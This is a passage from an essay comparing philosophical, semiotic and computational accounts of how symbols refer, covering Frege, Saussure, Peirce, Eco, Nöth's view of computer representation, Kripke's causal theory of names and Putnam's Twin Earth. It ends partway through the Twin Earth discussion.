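# Can computers explain how symbols refer? Computational and philosophical theories of meaning compared

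## What a theory of meaning has to explain

A theory of meaning explains what words, sentences and other symbols mean, or why they mean it. Philosophers, logicians and linguists have built such theories since the late nineteenth century, and scholars of semiotics, the general study of signs, have done so largely separately. Computer scientists took up the subject for a practical reason. Programs that store facts about the world store them as symbols, and their designers have to decide which symbol goes with which fact. These groups disagree about what makes a symbol be about a particular thing, and sometimes about whether the others are addressing that question.

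Suppose a night-shift worker in a windowless room wonders whether she will need her coat. A colleague coming in from the street pushes a slip of paper marked HOT under the door, and she leaves the coat on its hook.

A theory of meaning has to explain why the printed word "HOT" is about the weather. The word does not resemble heat, and English speakers could have used the same three letters for cold days. A Russian reader could take the capitals for Cyrillic ones and read them as "not", a form of the Russian word for a musical note. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, made the point with handwriting, noting that the strokes that count as an A in Edinburgh might count as an H in Chicago, and that one tribe's picture might be another tribe's word. He also asked what "cat" has that "glurg" lacks, and examining the ink more closely will not answer that.

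### Two questions about one word

The written word "hot" is about heat because "hot" means hot in English, but that leaves the question of why it means that in English. The philosopher David Lewis separated the question of what words mean from the question of why they mean it, and warned in 1970 that "only confusion comes of mixing these two topics". *Theories of Meaning* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the two topics semantics, which assigns meanings to the expressions of a language, and metasemantics, which states the facts that give the expressions those meanings. It compares them to two questions an anthropologist can ask about a group's table manners: which acts count as rude, and what it is about these people that makes them subject to this code rather than another. She could answer one question completely and still have no idea how to answer the other.

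A semantics for English has to explain how people understand sentences they have never met before, as well as what individual words mean. The German logician Gottlob Frege argued that people can do this only because they build the meaning of the whole from the meanings of the parts. For example, someone who already understands the words and grammar of "hot now, but take an umbrella" can understand the sentence the first time they read it. Theories that respect this principle are called compositional. A metasemantics explains why words have the meanings they do, for instance by appeal to speakers' intentions, the causes of their words, or the history of a community's habits.

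A programmer can write a table that pairs the string HOT with temperatures above thirty degrees. The table provides a semantics for HOT but not a metasemantics, because it doesn't explain why HOT has that meaning. The pairing holds because the programmer, who already knew what "hot" meant, chose it. Much discussion of computers and meaning confuses the two.

### Reference, sense and aboutness

The simplest semantics pairs each expression with the thing or things it picks out. The name "Venus" is paired with a planet, and "hot" is paired with all the hot things. This relation is called reference.

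Meaning involves more than reference. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet a person who learned the two names on different occasions can believe that the morning star is shining and doubt that the evening star is. If each name contributed only its referent, she would be believing and doubting the same claim, and so contradicting herself, when in fact she just doesn't know some astronomy. Frege proposed that expressions have a sense as well as a reference, where the sense is the way an expression presents its referent. "The morning star" presents Venus as a bright point before sunrise, and "the evening star" presents it as a bright point after sunset. The same distinction applies to predicates. On the textbook assumption that all animals with hearts have kidneys and vice versa, "has a heart" and "has a kidney" pick out the same animals, but they are not synonyms.

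Many things besides words are about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, lists examples including a belief about the weather in South Bend, Indiana, the lines on a map of that city and the needle of a car's fuel gauge. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality, and intending to do a thing is only one case of it. The name "Zeus" is an unusual case because it purports to be about something, but Zeus doesn't exist. Speaks explains that many philosophers find this manageable because, on the widely held view that an expression's content determines what it refers to, "Zeus" can have a content that happens to determine no referent.

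The fuel gauge will do for two more terms. The needle is a representation, an item that stands for something and can do so wrongly. Its content is the condition it represents, for instance that the tank is a quarter full, and this remains its content when the float has jammed and the tank is dry. A street map is a representation of a more elaborate sort, a model: a structure whose parts and relations are meant to match those of something else, so that where two lines cross on the paper two streets cross in the city. (Logicians also speak of models, meaning an assignment of objects to the symbols of a formal language. "Interpretation" is a safer word for that.)

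We take the needle to be about something only because engineers built the gauge for drivers to read. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the intentionality of pictures, signposts and words likewise seems to come from the minds that produce them. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, which a thing has by itself, from derived intentionality, which it gets from those who make, use or interpret it. This distinction helps defend the philosopher Franz Brentano's 1874 thesis that only minds have intentionality. Words and maps look like counterexamples, but the thesis can be kept for original intentionality because theirs is derived.

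Most recent theorists have then asked what the original kind consists in. The philosopher Jerry Fodor did not expect physicists ever to list aboutness among the basic properties of matter, and concluded, in a line Speaks quotes, that "if aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Philosophers call the attempt to find that something else naturalising content.

### Three tests

Any account of what makes the slip mean hot must deal with three difficulties. Much of the argument between philosophers and computer scientists is over whether a favoured account resolves these difficulties or tacitly assumes them away.

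A theory of meaning first has to explain error. If the colleague is lying, or has a fever, and writes HOT on a freezing night, the word still means hot, which is why the worker ends up shivering. If the word meant whatever condition caused someone to write it, it would have meant cold that night, and nobody could ever write anything false. A theory passes the misrepresentation test if it explains how a representation can be about one thing while something else causes it.

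In the sense of "means" that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* takes from the philosopher Paul Grice, smoke means fire because there is no smoke without fire. The word "fire", however, is often used where nothing is burning. Some philosophers conclude that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent, and on that view smoke carries information but doesn't represent anything. This is awkward for any theory that starts from reliable connections between signs and their causes, because the more reliable the connection, the less room it leaves for mistakes.

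To pass the determinacy test, a theory must explain why a word has one meaning rather than another that fits its use equally well. Suppose the colleague is honest and has written HOT on every warm night for years. On all those nights, the tar on the road was also soft and the worker did well to leave her coat behind. The record therefore fits "it is hot", "the tar is soft" and "leave your coat" equally well.

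Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a vending machine built in the United States that goes into a certain internal state when someone inserts a quarter. Some metal slugs put it into the same state. The machine could therefore be a quarter-detector that slugs can fool, or a faultless detector of quarters-or-slugs. Dennett argues that only the intentions of the people who design, own and use the machine determine which it is. He then imagines shipping it to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins of 1966 to 1984 were struck by American mints on the same stock as U.S. quarters, so standard vending machines cannot tell them apart. If a Panamanian drinks company picks the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, a U.S. quarter counts as a slug and accepting one becomes a mistake, even though the mechanism has not changed.

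Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the disjunction problem, after the "or" in "quarter-or-slug". They disagree about whether anyone has solved it. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University who took it as accepted wisdom that no one had, and that the whole attempt to naturalise content had failed. The post's author thought the attempt had made important progress, and reports that the three treated this view as hopelessly naive.

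The last test is the regress test. The slip means hot because the colleague and the worker take it to mean hot. But taking it that way is a matter of having thoughts about heat, and those thoughts are about something too. If they get their content from an inner reader who consults an inner slip, that reader's understanding also needs explaining, and so on without end. A theory passes if it eventually stops appealing to interpreters whose own meanings it leaves unexplained. Block contrasts marks on a page, which need a reader, with representations in the brain, at least some of which cannot need one.

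There are several ways to stop the regress. According to Block, John Searle holds that intrinsic meaning arises from the causal powers of the brain and that explaining it is not part of semantics. Others look for a natural relation, causal or historical, that could give a state its content without an interpreter. Dennett rejects the assumption that started the regress. When he proposed the vending machine as an example, Fodor answered that it was irrelevant, since artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett replied that people are fancier vending machines. Natural selection, which has no intentions, plays roughly the same role for human beings as the drinks company does for the machine, and he sees no deeper fact about what anyone's thoughts really mean. He listed Fodor, Searle and Saul Kripke among his opponents, and W. V. Quine, Ruth Millikan and "almost everyone else in AI" among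 his allies.

If original intentionality is a real and special property, anyone who credits a computer's symbols with meaning must explain where the computer gets it. If Dennett is right that everyone's meanings are derived, then it is no objection to a machine that its meanings are derived too.

Meeting one of these tests can also make another harder to meet. A theory that ties a symbol directly to whatever causes it avoids the regress, because no interpreter is involved, but it makes error hard to explain. Appealing to what users intend the symbol for can explain error, but it brings back the regress.

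### The claim about computers

Some writers on computing hold that semiotics classifies signs without explaining how a symbol connects to a thing, and that computers now provide that explanation. *Is semiotics bullshit?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, puts the complaint about semiotics bluntly. The opening poster describes spending an hour with a semiotics professor and still being unable to name "one meaningful claim made by semioticians", and adds that nobody needs a 300-page book to learn that the C on a tap means cold water.

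One conversation is weak evidence about a discipline, and the poster later allowed that most famous semioticians do not use this professor's scheme. Others in the thread defended Charles Sanders Peirce, one of the founders of semiotics. The poster softened a little after reading the anthropologist Clifford Geertz on Balinese cockfights, and decided that semiotics was useful as an attitude, or a set of things to look for. The remaining complaint is that semiotics does not explain anything, which fits some semioticians better than others. According to *Representation in semiotics and in computer science* (Nöth, 1997), one line of the tradition, which includes Ferdinand de Saussure, excludes reference from the sign by definition, while another, which includes Peirce, makes it part of the sign.

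The positive half of the claim, that computers supply the account, is harder to assess, because people mean at least three things by it.

On the theory reading, computing provides a metasemantics, in which facts about programs make a symbol mean what it does. These might be the procedure a word sets off, the symbol's place among other symbols, or a signalling habit, as when two simulated agents learn by trial and error to use an arbitrary signal for hot weather. If this worked, computing would have done what semiotics did not, but it has to face all three tests without help from the programmer. The computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, whom Nöth quotes, argued that it could not, because nothing in the operation of a program depends on anyone's viewing its symbols as representing anything. They concluded that representation is "in the mind of the beholder". Nöth resists this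 for one class of machine, a robot that senses and avoids obstacles and revises its internal representation of its surroundings as it learns from experience. The general difficulty is usually called the symbol grounding problem, after the title of a 1990 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols to the world and not only to more symbols.

The test-bed reading makes a weaker claim, that programs are worked examples for trying out theories developed elsewhere. If a philosopher claims that some arrangement is enough for meaning, a programmer can build it and see whether it produces anything that deserves to be called meaning. In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport describes artificial intelligence in this spirit as "computational philosophy", which can reveal which aspects of cognition are computable without necessarily revealing how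 humans perform them. If simulated agents that started with no common language acquired a signal for hot weather, this would refute anyone who thought it impossible, but it would not show that English speakers acquired their word in the same way.

The vocabulary reading makes the smallest claim, that computing has contributed some new words for an old relation. Nöth gives it some support by noting that the psychologist Stephen Palmer's definition of a representation, as something that stands for something else, resembles the medieval formula for a sign, *aliquid stat pro aliquo* ("something stands for something"). He sees the same resemblance in the computer scientist Allen Newell's explanation of designation as "standing for" or "aboutness". The new vocabulary can still be more exact than the old. Palmer went on to define a representational system as a pair of structures together with a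 mapping from the represented objects to the representing ones that preserves at least some of their relations. But this definition doesn't explain why the mapping should count as a representation of one thing rather than of others that may share its structure.

It is easy to confuse these readings. A programmer produces a simulation that works, which is evidence for the test-bed reading, and announces that the problem of meaning is solved, which is the theory reading. *Computation and its Connotations* discusses Leif Weatherby's argument that large language models bear out Saussure's hypothesis that linguistic meaning comes mainly from differences among arbitrary signs. If he is right, the theory came from semioticians, and computers have supplied the evidence for it.

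## What semiotics says about signs and things

The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure thought it naive to treat a language as a set of labels, with one word for each kind of thing. He objected that this view assumes people have their ideas ready before they have words for them, and that it makes linking a name to a thing look easy. He taught this in Geneva between 1907 and 1911. Colleagues assembled his *Course in General Linguistics* from students' notes and published it in 1916, and it became one of the founding texts of semiotics.

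### Saussure's two-part sign

Saussure held that a linguistic sign joins "not a thing and a name, but a concept and a sound-image". He called the concept the signified and the sound-image the signifier. The sound-image is the mental impression of a sound, which is why we can recite a poem to ourselves without moving our lips. Both parts of the sign are in the mind, so a sheep in a field is not part of the sign "sheep".

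The pairing of a word's sound with its concept is arbitrary. Nothing about the idea of a sister calls for the sounds of the French word *sœur*, and an ox is *bœuf* in French but *Ochs* in German. Even imitations of noises are partly conventional. A dog's bark, for example, is *ouaoua* in French. Yet speakers cannot change these pairings at will. One person who starts calling sheep "glurgs" will not change English, and Saussure thought that even the whole community could not do so by decision, because each generation inherits its language from the last.

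Saussure distinguishes a word's signification from its value. To know what a five-franc coin is worth, he says, you need to know that you can exchange it for a certain amount of something different, such as bread, and how it compares with other coins. You can likewise "exchange" a word for an idea, which he calls its signification. The word also has a value, which depends on the other words around it.

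French speakers use *mouton* for both the animal and its meat, while English speakers call the animal "sheep" and the meat "mutton". When a French farmer and an English farmer point at the same flock, they use *mouton* and "sheep" for the same animals, so the two words have the same signification. They differ in value, because English has a separate word for the meat and French does not. If English speakers stopped using "mutton" and called the meat "sheep" too, the value of "sheep" would change, even though the form of the word and the animals would stay the same. Saussure makes the same point about three French verbs for fearing when he says that if *redouter* did not exist, its content would go to its competitors, *craindre* and *avoir peur*.

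Saussure concluded from such cases that concepts have no positive content of their own, and that their most precise characteristic is "in being what the others are not".

Saussure's comparison of "sheep" with *mouton* shows only that neighbouring words help to fix where a word's boundary runs. To explain the difference between the two words, he had to mention meat on a table. If he had told us only that English has two terms where French has one, we could not have worked out that the terms concern livestock. Renting a house follows the same pattern, since French has the single verb *louer* for what both landlord and tenant do, while German has *vermieten* and *mieten*. Saussure's comparison of a word to a coin has the same problem. A coin that bought nothing would be worth nothing, however exactly we knew its ratio to other coins. In his scheme a word is exchanged for an idea, but he also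 says that the idea is initially nothing apart from its relations to other ideas.

Saussure deliberately left the things that signs refer to out of his theory. He wanted linguists to study a language as a community has it at a given time, and he dismissed the question of how speech began as "not even worth asking", since nobody has ever recorded an act of first naming. He does offer part of a metasemantics, in which a community's inherited habits explain why a particular sound goes with a particular concept. The slip of paper marked HOT means hot because generations of English speakers have passed the pairing on. He doesn't ask what makes the concept a concept of heat rather than of something else.

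### Peirce's three-part sign

The American philosopher and logician Charles Sanders Peirce independently developed a theory of signs, beginning in the 1860s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains it with a molehill. The molehill is the sign, the mole is its object, and the understanding a gardener reaches on seeing the molehill is what Peirce called the interpretant. The molehill can signify a mole because moles make molehills. Its colour and size, which vary with the soil and the mole, don't matter. The object also limits what can count as a sign of it. Droppings or a pattern of subsidence in the lawn would count, because they too show that a mole has been there.

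Peirce's account of signs includes the thing a sign stands for, which Saussure's doesn't. It also requires each sign to have an interpretation, or interpretant, and this creates a problem. In his early papers, Peirce took each interpretant to be a further sign of the same object, which needed its own interpretant, so the series could not end. A last sign would have no interpretant and so would not be a sign. The sign before it would then lack a proper interpretant and would not be a sign either, and so on back through the whole series. The same reasoning ruled out a first sign.

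Peirce at first held that an infinite series of signs comes before and after every sign. This did not trouble him, because he was arguing against the Cartesian idea that some thoughts owe nothing to earlier thoughts. By 1903 he had dropped the claim that an infinite series comes before every sign. Scholars disagree about whether he still believed that one comes after it, though he never explicitly gave up that claim.

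If interpretants were all there was to a sign, this would be a plain failure of the regress test, with each thought borrowing its meaning from the next. Peirce's way out, if he has one, is that every member of the series has the same object. So a lot depends on what connects a sign to its object, and here he distinguished three cases. An icon stands for its object because the two share some quality, as a portrait resembles the sitter. An index has a connection with its object in fact, as a weathercock has with the wind that turns it. A symbol stands for its object by a convention or general rule, as "man" and *homme* do. (Saussure used "symbol" almost the other way round. For him a pair of scales is a symbol of justice because it is not wholly arbitrary, and he advised against using the term for words.)

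Peirce at first treated icons and indices as minor because his main interest was logic, and signs such as weathercocks can't be used to build arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have changed his mind because of his work in the early 1880s, when he and his student Oscar Mitchell developed quantification theory, the logic of "all" and "some", independently of Frege. That logic has to deal with individual things that no description singles out. Suppose two identical suitcases are on an airport carousel. Any description that fits one fits the other, but a traveller can still point and say "that one". Peirce classed expressions that pick things out in this way as indices, and concluded that logic needs them. He also came to think that some symbols have an indexical side.

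This gives him a link between signs and things that doesn't depend on other signs. The word on the night-shift worker's slip is a general symbol that would apply equally well to Cairo in July. It is about the street outside tonight because a colleague who had just come in from that street pushed it under the door.

But Peirce's index does not explain error. If a practical joker heaps earth on the lawn, the heap is not a false sign of a mole, because on this account something that doesn't show a mole's presence is not a sign of one. The mistake is the gardener's, and Peirce can locate it in the interpretant, the gardener's thought that there is a mole. He must then explain why that thought is about moles when no mole was involved.

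### Eco and the referential fallacy

The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco started from the possibility of error. His *A Theory of Semiotics* (1976) separates a theory of codes, which deals with what expressions mean in a culture, from a theory of sign production, which deals with what people do with them, including mentioning things in the world. Eco wanted to keep referents out of the theory of codes, and he called the contrary view the referential fallacy. Bertetti, in *Dalla fallacia referenziale allo zoccolo duro dell’essere* (2019), explains this fallacy as the belief that the content of a sign must correspond to some state of the world. Eco replies that signs can signify what is not the case. He even makes this a criterion, so that anything somebody could use to lie is a sign and the theory of codes should study it.

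Eco's working example is an engineer who wants signals about the water at a watergate. Four signal elements, A to D, can form sixteen pairs. The engineer keeps four of them, AB, BC, CD and AD, and assigns each to a different state of the water. Eco adds in a note that the code stays valid "even if the machine … lies", since the signals convey notions about states of the water and not the states themselves. This deals with one half of the misrepresentation test, because AB has the same content whether the water is at the level AB stands for or the float has stuck. That content comes from the engineer, who assigned it. Eco says that the receiving apparatus doesn't understand anything and that the signals have contents only for the engineer. So the theory of codes describes derived intentionality but does not address original intentionality.

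Eco had other arguments against starting from referents. He cited the morning star and the evening star, and the word "unicorn", which like "Zeus" has no referent. In *La estructura ausente*, the Spanish edition of a book of 1968, he also asks what "dog" refers to. It can't be the dog next to the speaker. If it is all dogs, past, present and future, then it is a class, which nobody can perceive and which Eco suspects is really a concept. I don't think much of this last argument holds up, because the class of dogs has dogs as members and the concept doesn't.

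Peirce's index is the hardest case for Eco, since "this" seems to mean whatever the speaker is pointing at. Eco argues that "this" has a constant content, roughly "close to the speaker", which we can understand without a nearby object. For example, "I don't approve of a sentence like this" is intelligible even when nobody has uttered any other sentence. Eco is right about that, but he explains only what "this" contributes on every occasion, not how the traveller at the carousel picks out one suitcase. His account of pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat" has a similar gap. He says the speaker asserts that the properties the language attaches to the word "cat" coincide with those that a zoological code attaches to what she perceives. That compares one content with another, but doesn't explain what makes her perception a perception of the cat.

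None of this means that Eco thought words never refer. He liked to tell how, at the end of a convivial evening in the 1960s, either he or the French critic Roland Barthes declared that above all they must kill the referent. Bertetti reports that Eco called this a joking exaggeration. Semiologists of the time were studying advertisements and films, and when an advertisement shows an ice-cold glass of beer, whether the picture matches a real glass is less interesting than which cultural assumptions it plays on. In the foreword to *A Theory of Semiotics*, Eco lists an attempt to introduce a theory of referents as one of the book's new elements.

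Eco later went further in this direction. In *Semiotics and the Philosophy of Language* (1984), he gives up the idea that a sign is basically a coded equivalence, like an entry in a bilingual dictionary, and treats it as an invitation to infer one thing from another. He now calls general semiotics a philosophy of language, and asks whether a sign is a device for conveying a concept or for indicating things. He does not settle on one answer, but uses the sentence "at home I have ten cats" to show how tangled the notion of a sign is. The sign might be the word "cats", the content of the whole sentence, the fact about a particular house, or the conclusion that the speaker likes animals and probably can't keep a dog.

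The book also contains Eco's reply to the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who had argued that "smoke means fire" and "the word 'combustion' means fire" use "means" in different senses, and that a theory of evidence and a theory of linguistic meaning need not share any principles. Eco answers that philosophers since the Stoics have looked for a common basis, and that in both cases something stands for something else. He takes this as a reason to ask whether one mechanism lies behind both. That is reasonable, but being able to describe both cases as "standing for" something doesn't show that they share a mechanism.

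By 1997, in *Kant and the Platypus*, Eco had come to accept that reality limits which concepts people are likely to form. Cooks in different countries cut up an ox differently, which is why the names of some dishes are hard to translate, but it is very hard to imagine a cut that includes both the snout and the tail. These limits do not explain what makes a particular word refer to a particular thing.

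### Does semiotics have an account of reference?

After reading about Saussure, Phil Goetz, who opened the thread *Is semiotics bullshit?*, took Saussure's main contribution to be the idea that words operate through concepts in the mind and do not refer directly to things. He called this a crucial insight for logic, linguistics and artificial intelligence, but could not see that Saussure had added anything to what Frege, Alonzo Church and Rudolf Carnap had worked out by 1947 with far more logical rigour. Another participant objected that Saussure, who died in 1913, came before them. This is true of Church and Carnap, but Frege published his distinction between sense and reference in 1892. Goetz replied that he meant only that there was little to gain from Saussure now, though he found Saussure's version simpler and easier to understand.

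Goetz is right about the rigour, but the logicians' work is less like Saussure's than he suggests. Frege's sense is a way of presenting a referent, and Carnap wanted to explain how an expression's meaning relates to what it applies to. Saussure's signified does not lead to anything outside the language. Its place depends on the other signifieds around it, an idea with no obvious counterpart in Frege. So the logicians were working on a different problem from Saussure's, and theirs was the one that concerns reference.

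Another commenter in the thread suggested that two semioticians could agree on the correct interpretation of every text and still disagree about what makes it correct, just as mathematicians agree that 2 + 2 = 4 but disagree about what the statement is about. A theory of signs might be meant to answer this metasemantic question. Goetz asked whether such disagreements affect anything outside themselves. The commenter replied that arguments about the foundations of mathematics had led to Gödel's theorems and automated theorem proving, but nobody in the thread gave a comparable result from semiotics.

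Saussure has no account of reference, and he would probably not have disputed this. A linguist can compare the vocabularies of French and German without one, but it is needed to explain why a symbol is about the weather. Peirce does have an account. He held that signs have objects, and he used the index to explain how some signs connect with them. But his explanation works best where error is impossible, and for ordinary words it falls back on convention and interpretation. Eco's theory is somewhere between the two. It allows for mentioning things, but describes this mostly as a matching of contents.

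*Semiotics* (2003), a page in the statistician Cosma Shalizi's online notebooks, argues that semioticians have agreed on almost nothing except that communication consists of encoding and decoding. He holds that Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson refuted this idea in their book *Relevance* (1986), and he quotes their description of the field as "institutional success and intellectual bankruptcy". This objection applies more to Eco's earlier watergate account than to his work of 1984, since he had by then put inference at the centre. Shalizi also doubts, as Harman did, that words and rain clouds are signs in the same sense.

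### Representation in semiotics and in computer science

Computer scientists took over the word "representation" with much of its ambiguity. Nöth finds that semioticians have used it for a sign as a whole, for the mark or sound that signifies, for the interpretant (in Peirce's theory, a new sign that translates an earlier one), for signs that resemble their objects, and for the relation between sign and object. In computer science, Allen Newell uses it for a structure inside the machine that designates something. Elaine Rich, in a textbook on artificial intelligence, uses it for what a program produces when it turns the sentence "Spot is a dog" into the formula Dog(Spot). Nöth classes this formula as an interpretant because it translates the sentence into a new sign.

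He also finds all three of Peirce's connections inside computers. A string such as "Dog" is a symbol because the choice of string is arbitrary. Under Stephen Palmer's mapping, which preserves relations, a representation is a kind of icon, as a diagram is. Theorists of computing have most neglected the index, although it occurs throughout a running machine, where one electrical state causes another and a symbol in one place gives access to a structure stored elsewhere.

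These indices mostly point from one part of the machine to another. Nöth distinguishes signification, a sign's relation to its interpretant, from denotation, its relation to an object. He argues that a program that only processes sentences or pictures has signification but not denotation. It turns signs into other signs, without what he calls a "window to the world". If he is right, the complaint about Saussure also applies to much of computer science.

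Nöth makes an exception for the obstacle-avoiding robot, which he describes in Peirce's terms. Peirce distinguished the immediate object, the object as the interpreter already represents it, from the dynamical object, the real thing that the sign can only indicate. The robot starts with immediate objects that its programmer supplied. When it bumps into furniture, it meets dynamical objects, and it works out by trial and error a new representation of its surroundings, which it uses as its immediate object next time. Searle and Fodor deny that robots represent anything, because robots lack beliefs and desires. Nöth answers that Peirce never made beliefs and desires a condition of being a sign.

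That reply removes one difficulty, but the robot still has the same problem as Dennett's vending machine. When the robot swerves around a chair's shadow, it has made a mistake if its internal symbol denotes obstacles, but not if the symbol denotes dark patches on the floor. Nöth speaks of trial and error but doesn't explain what makes one of the robot's trials an error.

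## How philosophers explain reference: descriptions, causal chains and information

When Nöth's obstacle-avoiding robot avoids a shadow, it makes a mistake only if something determines that its symbol refers to obstacles. Philosophers in the tradition that began with Frege have asked what determines the reference of words, mostly starting with proper names. A name such as "Venus" has one referent, which can't be worked out from the meanings of the name's parts.

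### Names as descriptions

Frege held that a name refers to whatever its sense fits. In a note to his 1892 paper, he allowed that the sense can vary between speakers. One speaker may attach to "Aristotle" the sense "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great", and another "the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira". Frege thought this variation was tolerable in everyday language as long as both speakers referred to the same man.

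The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in *Knowledge by Acquaintance and Knowledge by Description*, a chapter of his 1912 book, that proper names "are usually really descriptions". A friend of Bismarck's might have thought of him by his face, while people who know him only from history might think of him as the first Chancellor of the German Empire. They are all talking about the same man because each description fits only him.

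Russell argued in *On Denoting* (1905) that descriptions do not work like labels. "The author of *Waverley* was a man" means that somebody wrote *Waverley*, that nobody else did, and that this person was a man. In modern notation, with W for "wrote *Waverley*" and M for "is a man", it is ∃x(Wx ∧ ∀y(Wy → y = x) ∧ Mx). No single part of the formula stands for the author. "The present King of France is bald" therefore makes sense even though France has no king, and it is false because it claims that there is one. The same analysis works for "Zeus" if the name is short for a description such as "the king of the gods".

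The theory seems to do well on two of the three tests. It leaves room for error, because a description can fit something that played no part in causing anyone to utter it, and a description that fits exactly one thing settles what the name refers to. The regress test is harder, because descriptions consist of words that need referents too. Russell noticed that "the first Chancellor of the German Empire" contains the word "German". He concluded that every description must ultimately rest on things the speaker is acquainted with, meaning directly aware of. These include the colours and shapes she sees (which he called sense-data), her own thoughts and memories, and general qualities such as whiteness, but not tables. On Russell's account, people know a table only as the physical object that causes certain sense-data. So he already needs causation to connect the mind to physical objects such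 as tables, and he does not explain acquaintance, which is itself a kind of aboutness.

### Gödel and Schmidt

In *Naming and Necessity*, lectures given at Princeton in January 1970, the American philosopher Saul Kripke restated the description theory as a list of theses so that he could test them one at a time. In his version, each speaker associates a cluster of properties with a name, and the name refers to the one thing that has most of them, with important properties counting for more. If no single thing qualifies, the name doesn't refer. Kripke adds the condition that the properties must not themselves depend on what the name refers to, so a man who resolves to use "Glunk" for the man he calls Glunk has not given the name a referent.

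Many speakers cannot give a description that fits only the person they are naming. Someone may know only that Richard Feynman is a physicist, which is also true of Murray Gell-Mann, but Kripke thinks this person still refers to Feynman when using the name "Feynman". Other speakers give a circular description. They say that Einstein discovered the theory of relativity, but can explain the theory only as Einstein's.

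Kripke's best-known case concerns people who do have a good description. Many people know only one thing about the logician Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no consistent set of axioms we could write down yields all its truths). Suppose that a man named Schmidt actually did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. The description "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic" then fits only Schmidt. If the theory is right, everyone who relies on that description has been talking about Schmidt, and they are right when they say "Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". Kripke thinks this is plainly wrong, because they have been talking about Gödel and what they say about him is false.

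The story shows that the theory still has a problem with error. It lets a speaker be wrong about a few of the descriptions in her cluster but not about most of them, because she refers to whatever fits most of them. But people are sometimes wrong about most of them. Kripke had learned that Richard Dedekind, not Giuseppe Peano, first discovered the Peano axioms for the natural numbers, yet people who knew nothing else about Peano were not referring to Dedekind when they said "Peano". Similarly, someone who thinks of Columbus only as the first man to realise that the earth is round is not referring to some ancient Greek.

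One repair is to replace "the man who proved the theorem" with "the man to whom people attribute the proof". But people can attribute a proof to Gödel only if they are already referring to him. If everyone in a community relied on this description, it would be circular and would not identify anyone. The British philosopher P. F. Strawson suggested that a speaker may borrow her reference from one other person, as in "the man Joe calls Gödel". Kripke replies that she may have forgotten or misremembered who that person was. If she picked up "Cicero" from people discussing a Roman orator, but thinks she got it from Jones, who uses it for a German spy, her word still refers to the orator.

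Not everyone shares Kripke's judgement about Schmidt. Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich put a version of the story to students in the United States and Hong Kong, and the American students gave Kripke's answer more often. Wolfgang Schwarz, who quotes one of their questions on his blog, thinks they set up the experiment badly. The result is hard to interpret because asking whom a person is talking about can mean two things. If someone mistakes Jones for Smith at a distance and remarks that Smith is raking the leaves, Kripke grants that in a sense he refers to Jones, although "Smith" is still Smith's name. Students who answered "Schmidt" may have meant this other sense. The real cases of Peano and Feynman also support Kripke's argument, independently of the story.

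### Names passed from speaker to speaker

Kripke's picture of naming starts with something like a baptism. Parents name a baby and talk about him to their friends, who mention him to other people, and the name spreads. Kamp (2022), in *The Links of Causal Chains*, describes the first step as introducing a label that gives those involved a convenient way to refer to its bearer. A stranger who later overhears "Feynman" in a market can use the name to refer to Feynman, even if she doesn't know how it reached her, because her use descends through other people's uses from ones that go back to the man himself.

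The baptiser can point at the thing or describe it. Kripke's example of naming by description is Neptune, on the assumption that the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier named it before anyone had seen it, as the planet disturbing the orbits of certain others. The description fixes what "Neptune" refers to, but it doesn't become the meaning of the name. Neptune would not have disturbed those orbits if something had knocked it off course a million years ago, but it would still have been Neptune.

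The causal picture deals well with mistakes about the bearer of a name. A speaker's beliefs about Gödel can nearly all be false and still be about Gödel, because they don't determine whom she is talking about. The picture does less well on the regress test, for a reason Kripke himself gives. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, his use of the name has a causal history that leads back to the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark. Since the causal history is not enough, Kripke adds that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she learned it from.

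That intention is about a word, another speaker, and what the speaker refers to with it, so it already has the property that a theory of reference is supposed to explain. Kripke acknowledges that his outline "takes the notion of intending to use the same reference as a given", and says that he is offering a better picture than the description theory, but does not claim to have a rigorous theory. A parrot that picks up "Feynman" from a physicist also stands at the end of a causal chain, but few people would say that it refers to him. Whether a language model that has learned names from people's sentences is more like the parrot or the stranger in the market depends partly on whether it has the intention Kripke requires. So the chains explain how reference spreads among people who can already think about names and what other people mean by them, but not how anyone came to be able to do that.

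Even the intention may not be enough. A teacher who needs a name for an invented character tells his class that George Smith squared the circle, and a man of that name happens to live next door to him. Kripke doubts that the pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour.

### Twin Earth and the division of linguistic labour

Hilary Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), made a similar argument about words for kinds of thing. Earlier philosophers had assumed that knowing a word's meaning is being in a psychological state that does not require anything outside the speaker to exist. They had also assumed that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things it applies to. If both assumptions are true, the words of two people in the same psychological state must apply to the same things.

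Putnam imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is a compound he calls XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, and English speakers there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart, so Oscar₁ on Earth and Oscar₂ on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue when they used the word. But Oscar₁'s word applied to H₂O and Oscar₂'s to XYZ, as chemists could have discovered about fifty years later. If that is right, two people can be in the same psychological state and mean different things by the same word.

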